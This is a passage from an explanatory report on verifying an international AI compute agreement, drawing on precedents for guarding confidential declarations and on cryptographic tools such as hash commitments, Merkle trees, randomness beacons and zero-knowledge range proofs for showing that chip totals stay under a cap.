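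UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country, and Iraq never let them back. A year later, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission whose staff were UN employees. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them any in return.

The intelligence went straight from the hidden antennas to the Americans, so the spying would have been possible even if no UNSCOM employee had leaked anything. A compute agreement might also put foreign cameras and sensors inside data centres, where a hidden receiver could collect far more than a count of the chips.

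Baker and colleagues suggest two precautions based on IAEA practice. Inspectors would read the measuring devices' logs on site, under the owner's supervision, so the devices wouldn't need to transmit anything. The owner could also take apart a random sample of the devices to look for unauthorised functions. The IAEA has wider powers under the Additional Protocol, which lets its equipment send data to headquarters automatically, though the arrangements must take account of commercial secrets.

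### What happens to a custodian that leaks?

If a state alleges a breach, the OPCW's Director-General must investigate. The Director-General can suspend a suspected employee and must issue an interim report if the inquiry takes more than three months. Current staff face disciplinary measures. Former staff can receive a written censure, be barred from working for the organisation again or lose benefits such as money in its provident fund.

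OPCW staff normally have legal immunity for their official work. If a staff member leaks confidential information, the Director-General can waive that immunity in serious cases so that a national court can try the person. This works only if a country with jurisdiction has a suitable law and is willing to prosecute. If a government appears to be responsible for a leak, the Director-General can take the matter to the OPCW's Executive Council, and the government is supposed to take legal action at home, possibly against its own officials.

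Disputes between a state and the organisation go to a confidentiality commission with 20 members, four from each of five regions. The commission tries to mediate and, if that fails, writes a report with non-binding recommendations. Two states in a dispute with each other can agree in advance to accept its decision as binding.

This procedure does little for a company whose secret has leaked. The company has to rely on its government to complain, and the Chemical Weapons Convention exempts the OPCW from liability for breaches by its staff. An operator would therefore have no claim against the agency for lost business.

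A compute agreement could require the custodian to hold insurance or pay into a compensation fund, but the loss from a leak would be hard to measure. If B learned that A had installed 24,000 newer chips, A would have to show how much this had worsened its next deal. B could answer that it had worked out the expansion from permits and satellite images. A fixed payment for each proven leak would avoid the argument, but it would probably be either too small to matter to a large operator or too large for the agency to afford.

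A state could also punish the custodian by refusing to file more declarations. This would hurt the custodian, but it would also prevent the other parties from checking the state's chips. A government that already wanted to leave the agreement might welcome an excuse to stop filing.

Since nobody can undo a leak, a custodian's best deterrent is probably a high chance of catching the person responsible. The custodian could log every time someone opens a record and give each reader a copy with small, hidden differences in layout. After the Natanz leak, such marks might have shown which delegation's copy had reached the press. They wouldn't help against someone who memorised a single number, which may be all a rival needs.

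### Harder for chips than for chemicals

The countries most likely to run a compute agreement are home to the largest competing firms. Scher and colleagues expect the MIRI draft's Executive Council to admit other powerful states after the United States and China, but want it small enough to decide quickly. An operator in a third country would send its site list to an agency that answered to the home governments of Amazon, Google and Huawei.

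Both governments would also have a stronger commercial motive to look at the records than most governments have with chemical data. American officials use chip data to design export controls, and Chinese officials could use the same data to see where their own industry was falling behind. An official could use what she had read when deciding which firms to subsidise, without handing a file to any company, and breach procedures would be unlikely to detect it.

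The agency would need people who can judge the capacity of a hall full of servers by looking at it, and many of them work for the companies it would inspect and might want to return. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the following five years, and the annex's ban on disclosure has no end date. Five years would be long enough to protect chip counts, which lose much of their value within one or two. The greater risk is that a recent inspector joins a rival and, without disclosing any number, advises it to order more chips than it had planned. Barring inspectors from working for any operator for a year or two after they leave would reduce this risk but make recruitment harder.

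A single database would attract hackers too. In April 2018, Dutch officers caught four Russian military intelligence agents at a hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. In the boot of their hired car, the agents had equipment for breaking into wireless networks. Criminals may be as interested as spies. In 2016, hackers broke into a filing system at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, and stole companies' results before publication. The regulator later alleged that traders made at least $4.1 million by using them. A thief with a worldwide chip register could trade on Nvidia's sales in the same way.

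The register might also contain military secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that future treaties may cover these uses. It describes a trade-off between transparency and security, in which the information a state reveals to prove its compliance may also make it less safe. If military chips count towards a cap, a government may refuse to give their locations to any outside custodian, even one with a good record of protecting commercial data.

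### Storage in the AI proposals

Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies and police to help the MIRI draft's inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body, find existing chips by combining supply-chain records, power data, whistleblower tips and other evidence. This would make it harder to keep sites hidden, but it would bring the technical body close to the kind of relationship with intelligence agencies that ruined UNSCOM's reputation. Blix's one-way rule would be hard to apply, because the American and Chinese governments would supply much of the intelligence and also be in charge of the technical body.

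Baker and colleagues pay more attention to storage. They are mainly concerned with training data and users' prompts, which a verifier might need in order to check how an AI company used its chips. Their options include

- letting the owners of data keep it and hand it over when asked,
- deleting it after a short period, perhaps days,
- encrypting it in a secure building in the owner's own country,
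- storing only a random sample, and
- accepting the word of people who own very little data.

Some of these options would suit chip records better than others. Operators could easily keep their own registers, and local storage would reassure governments. Deleting records within days would make it impossible to compare serial numbers from one quarter to the next. Trusting small owners works for prompts because a large violation would require a huge number of them to collude. With chips, one company could split its hardware among many small subsidiaries, so an exemption for small owners would require checking who owned each one.

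Baker and colleagues also point out that some agreements need much less information. To check a limit on the computing power that a country or company owns, a verifier needs only declarations of ownership and a way to find large undeclared clusters. It doesn't need to know what the chips are doing. The custodian of the records for such an agreement could therefore do without customer lists, which TSMC and Samsung refused to give the US government in 2021.

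Harack and colleagues would rely partly on machines. One of their schemes would place special verification hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre, inspected and trusted by both sides, where computers would check sensitive data without showing it to either side. They think this could work within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Fewer people would read the records, though both sides would still have to trust the building and its equipment.

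For chip counts, a combination of the older methods could be used sooner. Operators would keep their full entries on site, as nuclear plants keep sensitive designs under seal. The national authority would hold each site's total, and the international agency would receive the country's total and a numbered list of sites without their owners' names. Every 90 days, inspectors would choose a few sites from the list at random and read their entries there.

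The invented country has eight sites, and inspectors would visit two each quarter. A false entry for one site would have a 25% chance of being selected in any quarter and a 68% chance over a year. The inspectors would see at most eight entries that year and take none of them away. The agency would still learn where the chosen sites were, and the list would not reveal a site that C had left off it.

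An operator that kept its own records could rewrite them when it heard that inspectors were coming. A seal on the filing cabinet would make this harder, and a cryptographic commitment would let the agency detect any change without holding the records.

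## How can a state commit to its inventory now and reveal it later?

An operator that keeps its own records can give an inspectorate a commitment, a short cryptographic value that fixes the records' contents without revealing them. If inspectors later ask for a record, they can check it against the commitment and detect any change. Researchers have been designing schemes like this for arms control since at least 1990, mostly for nuclear weapons, and many of their ideas would also work for data centres.

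### Hashes and commitments

Most of these schemes use a hash function, a public algorithm that turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used American standard, produces a hash of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing one digit of a serial number gives a completely different one. Cryptographers design these functions so that nobody can feasibly recover the data from its hash or find two pieces of data with the same hash.

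A commitment has to be hiding and binding. It is hiding if the person who receives it can't learn the data from it, and binding if the person who made it can't later open it to show different data. A simple commitment is

C = H(r, m)

where H is the hash function, m is the record and r is a random number. The state publishes C and keeps m and r to itself. To open the commitment it reveals both, and anyone can hash them again and compare the result with C.

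The random number is needed because chip counts are easy to guess. Suppose the invented country published a plain hash of the figure for A's site in North, and B knew the figure was below a million. B could hash every whole number up to a million in about a second on an ordinary laptop and see that 300,000 matched. If the government mixes in a random number 256 bits long, B has to guess that too, and there are about 10⁷⁷ possibilities.

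Random numbers also make identical records look different. B's site in North and D's site in South both have 100,000 H100-equivalents, so plain hashes of the two figures would be the same.

### Why commit before anyone asks to look?

Garwin (1990), in *Verification of Limits on Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE)*, proposed an early version of this approach for tanks, aircraft and other weapons. Each side would send the other a daily encrypted list of every battalion's weapons and their identification numbers. When inspectors picked a battalion at random, its side would supply the readable list and the key. The inspectors would then check that encrypting the list with that key gave exactly the encrypted list they already had. Garwin estimated the daily traffic for 60,000 weapons at 6 megabytes, about half of what a slow telephone line of the time could carry in a day.

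The chapter on secure declarations in the US National Academies' *Nuclear Weapons* (2005) considers encrypted files and hashes. An encrypted file contains the data, so a stolen key would expose it. A 32-byte hash can represent a register of any size and is too short to contain the data. But if the state loses its own copy, nobody can recover the records from the hash.

The National Academies wanted states to commit early because states won't exchange detailed inventories until they trust each other, but have little reason to trust each other until they have exchanged details. If they start with totals and add detail over the years, they spend the early years relying on the figures that are easiest to falsify, and they lose the chance to record what happened in those years. With commitments, a state can hand over its whole inventory in sealed form at the start and reveal it gradually.

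Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, point out that a state could also use old commitments to show where a particular nuclear weapon had been. A government could do the same for chips by publishing a commitment while it was still negotiating. It would then have to decide whether to leave out a data centre before it knew how strict the inspections would be.

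In 2019, Philippe, Glaser and Felten worked out a full design for North Korea in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*. The United States wanted a complete list of North Korea's nuclear sites early in any deal. North Korea had reason to fear that the talks would collapse and leave the Americans with a list of targets. Under the design, North Korean diplomats could arrive with a single hash on a piece of paper that committed them to the whole list. Scher and Thiergart include this kind of escrow among the cryptographic tools for AI agreements, where a state could likewise reveal its records as talks progressed.

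### Opening one site out of four

Checking a single hash of the whole register would require the state to reveal the whole register. Philippe and his co-authors therefore use a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes that commits the state to many records at once and lets it reveal each one separately.

Take just four sites from the invented country. Record 1 is B's site in North, record 2 is B's in South, record 3 is A's in South and record 4 is A's in North. Each record includes its own random number. The state hashes the records to get h₁ to h₄, then hashes the results in pairs:

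h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂)

h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

It publishes only the root. To open record 4, it hands over

- record 4, including the random number,
- h₃, and
- h₁₂.

The verifier hashes record 4 to get h₄. She hashes h₃ and h₄ together to get h₃₄, then h₁₂ and h₃₄ together to get the root. If it matches the published root, record 4 was in the declaration from the start. She learns nothing about the other three sites, because the random numbers prevent her from guessing what is behind h₃ and h₁₂. (The caption to the four-site diagram by Philippe and colleagues lists the equivalent of h₃₄ instead of h₁₂. That appears to be a slip, since the verifier can compute h₃₄ herself but can't reach the root without h₁₂.)

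Every doubling of the number of records adds one more hash to each opening. The invented country's eight sites would need three hashes.

### A leaf for every map square

In an ordinary list of sites, the number of records reveals the number of sites, unless the state pads the list with dummy records, as the National Academies suggest. The state can prove that a site is on the list by opening that site's record, but to prove that a site is not on the list, it has to open every record.

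The 2019 design avoids both problems by giving every point on a map grid its own record, or leaf, at the bottom of the tree. The grid for North Korea runs from 37.5° to 43.5° north and from 124° to 131° east, with a point every minute of latitude and longitude. That makes 7 × 6 × 60² = 151,200 points, spaced roughly 1.9 kilometres apart from north to south and 1.4 from east to west. Philippe and colleagues cite an estimate of 100 to 200 sites to declare, so at least 99.8% of the leaves would contain a commitment to nothing, which outsiders cannot distinguish from a commitment to a declared site.

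A point's coordinates also give its place in the tree. The easternmost column is number 420, or 110100100 in binary, and the southernmost row is number 360, or 101101000. Joined together, the two binary numbers form an 18-bit path from the root, where each bit determines whether to turn left or right. Since each point has only one path, the state can't claim later that it filed a site somewhere else. Opening a leaf takes 18 hashes, or 576 bytes.

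A country the size of the United States would need a few million points at the same spacing, which a computer could still handle easily. But data centres cluster more than missile bases do. Several operators in northern Virginia could share a square, and opening its leaf for one of them would expose the others. A finer grid would help, or each leaf could be the root of a smaller tree with one record per building.

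### One record in three levels

A state can open a leaf without revealing everything about a site. Philippe and colleagues put each record in nested messages. The outer message contains basic facts and the hash of an inner message, which contains more sensitive facts. For a nuclear storage site, the outer message might give the facility's type, coordinates and status, and the inner message might give the number of warheads and the amounts of uranium and plutonium.

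A record for A's site in North could have three levels.

| Level | Contents | When the state might open it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Map square; "commercial cloud company"; in use; hash of level 1 | When inspectors choose the site |
| 1 | 240,000 H100s and 24,000 newer chips, or 300,000 H100-equivalents; hash of level 2 | Just before the visit |
| 2 | 264,000 serial numbers; names of tenants | During the visit, and only in part |

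Each level needs its own random number. Otherwise anyone who had seen level 0 would have the hash of level 1 and could find the chip count by hashing guesses until one matched.

Level 2 should be its own small Merkle tree. An inspector who reads a serial number off a server could then ask the state to open only that entry, which would take 19 hashes and leave the other 263,999 entries sealed. Tenants' names could have a separate branch that the state might never open, since a verifier can check a limit on chips without knowing who rents them.

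An operator could hide its chip count from its own government by preparing levels 1 and 2 itself and handing over only the hash of level 1. The government would know where the site was and what kind of firm ran it, but it would be accountable to the verifier for a figure it had never seen. Few governments would accept that without doing their own audit.

### When did the state make the commitment?

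The level 0 message in the 2019 design also includes a random number supplied by the inspectors. The state can't know this number in advance, so its presence shows that the state made the commitment after receiving it. The state must also have made the commitment by the time it hands over the root. If inspectors send their number on 1 March and receive the root on 3 March, the state made the commitment between those dates.

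For later updates, the state signs each new root together with a hash of the previous signed root. The signature prevents the state from later denying that the root was genuine. Because each root is linked to the previous one, rewriting an old declaration would break every later one. Under the 90-day rule in the MIRI draft, the chain would grow by at least four roots a year. Two verifiers could compare their latest links to check that the state had given them the same history.

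The state should choose fresh random numbers for every update, even for sites where nothing has changed. Suppose it reused the old numbers for unchanged sites and opened A's site in North two quarters running. The verifier could then tell whether A had changed anything in South by checking whether h₃ had changed, and B might pay for that information.

### Checking a suspected site

The map grid is most useful when a verifier already suspects a particular place. She gives the state the coordinates, which correspond to a single leaf, and the state opens level 0 of that leaf. If the leaf contains a site, both sides can leave the details to a later inspection. If the leaf is empty, Philippe and colleagues would require a special inspection to show that nothing forbidden is happening there.

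Suppose C has an undeclared site in South with 150,000 H100-equivalents, and a satellite photographs its cooling equipment. The government can't then add the site to its declaration, because the root already commits it to an empty leaf. It has to let inspectors in or refuse, and either will probably expose C. Without the commitment, the government could claim that the site was always in its files and the inspectors hadn't reached it yet.

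But the verifier needs a reason to ask about that square. If she opened 100 squares a year at random on a grid the size of North Korea's, she would have less than a 0.1% chance of picking C's site. A hidden room of 100 chips would never show up on a satellite image, so its leaf could stay falsely empty for as long as the agreement lasted.

Each question also carries risks for both sides. It reveals to the state what the verifier's intelligence services have noticed, so the verifier might hold back to protect a source. And if she could ask as often as she liked, she could search the map square by square and reconstruct the list that the commitment was supposed to hide. An agreement would need a yearly limit on questions, perhaps with extra ones for a verifier who can show some evidence.

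### Who chooses what to open?

Philippe and colleagues expect the United States and North Korea to disagree about the order in which sites are revealed. The United States would gain confidence faster if inspectors could pick sites at random. North Korea might prefer to choose the sites itself, and would probably start with those that the Americans already knew about or that mattered least. That approach would suit a negotiation in which the two sides trade small concessions.

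A state that chooses the order in which its records are opened can leave a false one until last. If one of the invented country's eight records is false, the government can open the other seven first and pass every inspection for years. With a random order, there is a 50% chance that the false record is among the first four. The National Academies expect small random samples to build high confidence in a declaration that stays mostly sealed.

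A compromise would be to let the state exempt a few sensitive sites, such as military ones, and to draw at random from the rest. A state that wanted to hide a false record would then most likely put it among the exempt sites.

The draw must be impossible for either side to rig. If the state picks the random number, it can avoid drawing the false record. If the verifier picks it, she can steer inspections towards the sites that her own country's companies most want to know about.

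### Missile silos and a public lottery

*Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes a scheme that takes its random numbers from a public source. Its example is a hypothetical state that has 300 missile silos and promises to keep missiles in no more than 100 of them. With no treaty or inspectors, the state has to prove its claim to anyone who wants to check.

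A state with 300 silos publishes the coordinates of all of them. It also makes a secret, numbered list of 200 empty silos, adds a long random number to each entry, hashes each entry separately and publishes the hashes. Every six months, it shows publicly that one of the 200 is empty.

The state chooses the silo using a randomness beacon, a service that publishes an unpredictable number every minute or so. The University of Chile runs one that draws on earthquake readings and data from Santiago's public transport. Patton and Podvig also suggest the EuroMillions lottery, whose draws are televised and hard to dispute. In their worked example, the state takes the beacon's number at 19:30 UTC on the day before the demonstration. It divides the first 32 bits by 200, takes the remainder and adds one, which gives an entry between 1 and 200. The next 32 bits give a second entry in the same way.

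The draw picks entries 142 and 138. The state reveals both, with their random numbers, and observers check them against the published hashes. Entry 138 is Silo D-96 and entry 142 is Silo E-15. The beacon's number is even, so the rules select the lower entry, and the next day the state opens the cover of Silo D-96 for satellites or a live video. (The random numbers in the example have only ten digits. A modern graphics card could try all of them for all 300 silos within minutes, so a real list would need much longer ones.)

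Patton and Podvig open two entries to discourage the state from listing the same silo twice, though they acknowledge that the chance of finding a duplicate is small. A state with 150 missiles would have only 150 empty silos and would need 50 duplicates to fill its list, so two random entries would be the same silo only about 0.25% of the time. If the state made a new list for each demonstration, the chance of catching it this way would be about 5% over ten years. A map grid prevents duplicates because each location has exactly one leaf.

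A practised crew might empty a silo within a day, although Patton and Podvig think a day's notice is too short for the state to do so. They estimate that removing the front section with the warheads takes at least several hours and removing the rest takes several more.

A similar scheme for chips could cover empty data halls. A's site in North has 116 megawatts of unused power, and B or a foreign government might suspect that A has already filled the spare halls. A could commit to a list of empty halls and open a random one every few months. Each opening would reveal nothing sensitive except that the hall is empty, and A would find it difficult to clear thousands of servers out of a hall within a day unnoticed. However, repeated openings would disclose more of the list over time. Patton and Podvig calculate that their scheme would disclose 20 empty silos in a decade, but since each round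 opens two entries, the true figure could be as high as 40.

Two governments that distrust every public source of randomness can generate a random number together. Each picks a number and sends the other a commitment to it. Then both open their commitments and add the numbers. Neither can base its choice on the other's, so the sum is random if at least one of them chose its number at random. The rules must treat a refusal to open as a violation, because the side that opens second learns the result first and could otherwise block a result it dislikes.

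*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses such coin-flip protocols in a design for AI data centres. The design commits the operator to a record of what its chips do, which a compute declaration leaves out. Devices on every cable between a cluster and the outside world would hash all the data passing through. An auditor could later pick some of the hashes and have the operator send the original data to a secure facility for checking. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers.

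### A passport for every item

A declaration every 90 days leaves long gaps. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes closing them by having the state commit to every event as it happens. Each warhead has a "passport", a chain of entries that records each time someone moves, services or dismantles it. An entry has 11 fields, including the time, the location, the operation, the people responsible and the hash of the previous entry. Each field has its own random number, so the state can reveal the location without revealing the time.

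The other side receives a stream of commitments and can't tell which ones belong to the same warhead or how many warheads there are. At agreed intervals, it picks some commitments and asks the state to open certain fields. It learns that two entries belong to the same warhead only when the state opens the field containing the previous hash.

Servers could have passports too, with entries for delivery, installation, repair, transfer and destruction. The volume of data would be manageable. In Perry and Zhukov's tests, making a commitment took 157 milliseconds and checking an opened field took 77 milliseconds. At 10,000 updates a day for 30 years, the other side would store about 22 gigabytes. The invented country would send fewer updates than that, about 2,700 a day, if it had a million chips and each had one event a year.

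An opened field can reveal more than its own contents. In one of Perry and Zhukov's examples, the state opens an entry and shows that the operation was not a transport. The warhead must therefore have been in the same place at the previous entry, which is still sealed. Likewise, if A opened an entry for a repair in South, a verifier could infer where that server had been beforehand. The timing of commitments can also reveal information. If a convoy of lorries reaches A's site and the verifier receives 3,000 new commitments that evening, she can guess what they describe. Sending one new root at the same time every day would hide this, as long as the state sent one even when nothing had happened.

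The design is more developed than most. It came out of a project at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, whose team consulted American officials and showed a prototype to the State Department in 2023. In her foreword to a study from the same project, Pomper, Moon and colleagues' *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail* (2024), former American arms control negotiator Rose Gottemoeller stresses that any measure the United States asks of Russia will also apply to American bases, so the US military must be able to accept it. In a chip agreement, American cloud companies would have to open their records to Chinese inspectors on the same terms that Chinese companies opened theirs to American inspectors, and would presumably lobby to have fewer records opened.

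### Which hash function?

Russia and the United States might each suspect a hidden weakness in the other's hash function. Perry and Zhukov therefore hash everything twice, once with SHA-256 and once with a Russian standard, and put the two results side by side. To cheat, a state would have to find two different records that produce the same hash under both functions. An American-Chinese agreement could do the same with SHA-256 and SM3, China's standard.

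Placing the hashes side by side strengthens binding but not hiding. The commitment contains both hashes, so anyone who could work back from either one could recover the data. Philippe and colleagues refer to more elaborate combinations that keep each security property as long as one of the two functions has it.

Hash functions can also become insecure over time. In 2005 the National Academies described SHA-1 as secure and suggested it for declarations. Twelve years later, researchers produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. With such a method, a state could prepare an honest and a dishonest version of a record in advance, commit to both with one hash and decide later which to reveal. Philippe and colleagues note that cryptographers had expected the SHA-1 result for years, which would have given states time to commit again with a newer function. By trial and error alone,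 finding two records with the same 256-bit hash takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or roughly ten trillion years on a machine that makes a billion billion attempts a second.

States could replace a weakened hash function for new declarations, but they couldn't withdraw the hashes they had already shared. If someone learned to reverse the function in 2040, they could read the declarations from 2027. The chip counts would hardly matter by then, but the addresses of military data centres might still be sensitive.

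### False records and refusals

A commitment proves only that a record hasn't changed. If A's government commits to 260,000 H100-equivalents in North when the true figure is 300,000, the false record will still open and match the root. Inspectors have to count the chips to find the error, and tying a record to particular hardware is a separate problem. The commitment still helps inspectors because the government can't correct the figure after it hears which site they have chosen.

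Perry and Zhukov argue that the United States and Russia have their own reasons to keep accurate warhead records, since an error could mean losing track of a weapon. Keeping a second, false database consistent with the real one would also be laborious. Operators have a similar but weaker incentive, because they need to know which servers they have in order to repair them, insure them and bill customers. If the database that technicians use every day generated the commitments automatically, anyone who wanted to cheat would have to falsify it or maintain a false copy. This would make it harder for an operator to understate a site's count by 40,000, but not much harder to leave out a whole building with its own staff and systems.

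A state can also refuse to open a record. The National Academies compare a commitment to a sealed bid in an envelope that opens only with the bidder's cooperation. A government might say it had lost the random number or a disk had failed, and the verifier couldn't tell whether this was true. The agreement would need to set a deadline for opening records and treat a missed deadline as a violation, whatever the excuse.

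A state could also split the records among several holders, as with Shamir's method in the previous section, so that two of them could open a record without the state, but this would bring back the risk of leaks. Even someone who held only the random numbers could work out the chip counts by trial, so the numbers need the same protection as the records. Perry and Zhukov save storage by deriving all of a country's random numbers from one secret key, but anyone who stole that key could guess the contents of every simple field in the archive.

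### Inventories that keep changing

The North Korean design assumes a freeze in which the country would stop production and agree not to move anything between sites, and satellites would monitor the sites for movement. A sealed list could then stay accurate for years while inspectors worked through it.

Data centre inventories are unlikely to stay fixed like this. In 90 days, A added 24,000 chips in North, so an inspector who arrived on the 60th day would find thousands of chips that weren't in the last root. She couldn't tell whether A had installed them since then or left them out on purpose. Daily roots would limit this uncertainty to a single day's deliveries and would take very little computation. It would be harder to keep the records accurate to the day in every building, including those of small operators that might update their lists only a few times a year.

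A state could also reveal old records instead of current ones. A two-year-old chip count would be of little use to another state. But inspectors can't go back and count the chips, so they could only compare the old record with other evidence from the time, such as export records or satellite images.

### What the verifier keeps

Gradual disclosure lets a state control how quickly a verifier learns about its data centres and stop if the talks fail, but the verifier keeps whatever it has already seen. If a government with eight sites revealed the records of two every quarter, within a year the verifier would hold the same register that a conventional declaration would have provided on the first day. Operators would then depend on the verifier's secrecy rules, as they would under a conventional declaration.

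She may not need the last opening. If the country publishes its total of 1,000,000 H100-equivalents and opens level 1 for seven of its eight sites, she can subtract those seven from the total to get the eighth. Opening level 0 for every site and level 1 for only a few would slow this down.

It would also leave her unable to check the cap. The root doesn't show whether the sealed figures add up to less than 1,100,000, and adding the hashes of separate figures doesn't give the hash of their sum. With these commitments, she can be certain of the declared total only after the state has opened every chip count. To prove the total without opening them, the state needs a different kind of commitment that allows arithmetic on hidden numbers.

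## Can a state prove it is under a cap without revealing its total?

A state can prove that its declared chips stay under a cap while keeping the total and every operator's figure secret. It needs cryptographic commitments that anyone can add up without opening them, and a proof that the hidden sum is under the cap. For the invented country, these would take up about a kilobyte in total.

Such a proof is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, list three requirements: an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement, no prover can convince the verifier of a false one, and the verifier learns only that the statement is true. (Cryptographers call the first requirement completeness, which is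 unrelated to whether a declaration is complete.) Here the prover is the declaring state, and the statement is that the committed figures add up to no more than 1,100,000.

### Adding numbers without seeing them

The commitments come from Pedersen (1992), in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*. To commit to a number x, the state picks a random number r and publishes

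C = g^x × h^r

where g and h are fixed public numbers. The arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime, so the numbers wrap round.

A toy version uses g = 2, h = 3 and the prime 23. To commit to 3 with r = 4, the state calculates 2³ × 3⁴ = 648, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 23. To commit to 5 with r = 2, it calculates 2⁵ × 3² = 288, which leaves 12. Anyone can multiply the two commitments to get 48, which leaves 2. A commitment to 8 with r = 6 also gives 2, because multiplying powers adds their exponents. So anyone can add the hidden numbers, 3 and 5, by multiplying the commitments, without seeing either number.

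The first commitment, 4, hides its number perfectly. It could equally be a commitment to the number 4 with r = 8, or to any other number from 0 to 10 with a suitable r. Even someone with unlimited computing power couldn't tell which number the state chose.

The commitment is binding only if the state can't find a second way to open it. In the toy version a second way is easy to find, because 2⁸ leaves a remainder of 3, so h is g to the power of 8. Pedersen shows that anyone who can open a commitment in two ways can work out which power of g gives h. This power is called the discrete logarithm of h, and nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to find it when the numbers are large enough. Modern systems replace the whole numbers with points on an elliptic curve, which gives the same security with commitments of only 33 bytes.

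If one government chose g and h by itself, it could make h a power of g, keep the exponent secret, and later open its commitments to any figures it liked. Pedersen suggests that a trusted centre choose g and h, or that the participants choose them together by coin-flipping.

### From five figures to one headroom

Each of the five operators in the invented country has a commitment to its capacity, from A's 420,000 H100-equivalents to E's 50,000. The verifier multiplies the five and gets

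g^1,000,000 × h^R

where R is the sum of the five random numbers. She sees only the result and can't read the exponents. She then divides g^1,100,000 by it, which gives a commitment to 1,100,000 − 1,000,000 = 100,000, the country's headroom under the cap. The state now has to prove that this hidden number isn't negative.

For this it uses a range proof, a zero-knowledge proof that a hidden number lies between two stated limits. In binary, with 21 digits, 100,000 is 000011000011010100000. Numbers of 21 binary digits run from 0 to 2,097,151, so they can represent any headroom up to the full cap but no negative number. The state commits to each digit separately and proves two things:

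- every hidden digit is 0 or 1, and
- the digits, multiplied by 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, add up to the headroom.

The verifier can easily check the second by raising each digit's commitment to the power of two for its place and multiplying the results. If the state has chosen its random numbers to match, the product equals the headroom commitment.

The state's proof of the first is easier to understand through a simpler task, proving that a commitment C hides 0. In that case C = h^r, so the state only has to show that it knows r.

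1. The state picks a random number k and sends T = h^k.
2. The verifier replies with a random number c, the challenge.
3. The state sends z = k + c × r.
4. The verifier checks that h^z = T × C^c.

If C hid 1 instead, the state could pass only by guessing c before it sent T, or by computing a discrete logarithm. The verifier can't extract r from z because k masks it. She learns nothing else, since she could have produced T, c and z herself by picking z and c first and computing a T to fit. She can trust the proof only because she received T before she chose c.

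To prove that C hides a binary digit, the state has to show that either C or C/g hides 0, without showing which. (If C/g hides 0, C hides 1.) It runs both exchanges side by side, and the two challenges must add up to the verifier's c. The state can therefore pick one challenge in advance and fake that exchange, but it has to answer the other one honestly.

The two sides don't need to be in contact, because the state can calculate c by hashing its own messages. The proof is then a file that anyone can check. This step is easy to get wrong, and a prover may be able to cheat if the hash leaves something out. Bünz, Bootle and colleagues (2018) credit Jim Miller with finding a critical vulnerability in how an earlier version of *Bulletproofs*, their paper on the best-known range proof, described this step.

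The number of binary digits used in the proof can reveal information about the country's total. The headroom of 100,000 fits in 17 digits, but a 17-digit proof would reveal that the headroom was at most 131,071, and therefore that the country had at least 968,929 H100-equivalents.

### An operator with minus 150,000 chips

Suppose the declaration now includes C's extra site in South, with 150,000 H100-equivalents. The total is 1,150,000, over the cap. The government invents a sixth operator and commits to −150,000 for it. The product of the six commitments is again a commitment to 1,000,000, so the headroom proof passes.

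The trick works because the arithmetic wraps around at a very large number, so −150,000 is equivalent to that number minus 150,000. A state might prefer this to leaving out C's site, because inspectors who discovered the site would find it correctly declared.

Every operator's figure therefore needs its own range proof. A negative figure fails because it can't be written in 21 binary digits. Five figures of that length add up to less than 10.5 million, far too little to wrap round. *SoK*, a survey of range proofs by Christ, Baldimtsi and colleagues (2024), describes the same problem in digital currencies, where sending a negative amount would create coins out of nothing.

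### Converting chip types

An operator that reports its computing power in H100-equivalents could choose a conversion that favors it. Instead, the operator can commit to the number of chips of each type and let the verifier do the conversion. For example, raising a Pedersen commitment to the power of 5 multiplies the hidden number by 5.

A's site in North has 240,000 H100s and 24,000 newer chips, each worth 2.5 H100s. Exponents must be whole numbers, so the verifier counts in half-H100s. She raises the H100 commitment to the power of 2 and the newer chips' commitment to the power of 5, then multiplies the two. The result is a commitment to 480,000 + 120,000 = 600,000 half-H100s, or 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the same unit, the cap is 2,200,000, which takes 22 binary digits to write.

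Operators could submit a commitment for every chip type on an agreed list, with zeros for the types they don't own, so that outsiders couldn't tell who used Nvidia's chips and who used their own. With 40 types and five operators, 200 counts would each need a range proof. A method by Bünz and colleagues can combine many range proofs into one. Their combined proof for 256 numbers was 1,189 bytes long and took about six seconds to make on one laptop processor core.

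### Who knows which number?

To make the headroom proof, the government needs the total and the sum of the random numbers. In the simplest arrangement it also collects every operator's figure, as it would for an ordinary declaration. Operators could avoid giving the government their figures by using a joint computation, which the next section covers. The verifier, the public and the other operators see only commitments and proofs.

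B can still subtract its own 260,000 from the 1,100,000 cap and conclude that A has at most 840,000, compared with at most 740,000 if the country had published its total of 1,000,000. The cap proof protects A more over time, because the cap stays the same when A expands. Two published totals would have revealed A's 60,000 new H100-equivalents, but two cap proofs 90 days apart would show only that the country was under the cap both times.

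As with hash commitments, A has to pick a new random number each time. Otherwise B could divide A's new commitment by the old one, which would cancel the random part and leave g^60,000. B could then find the 60,000 by trying every number.

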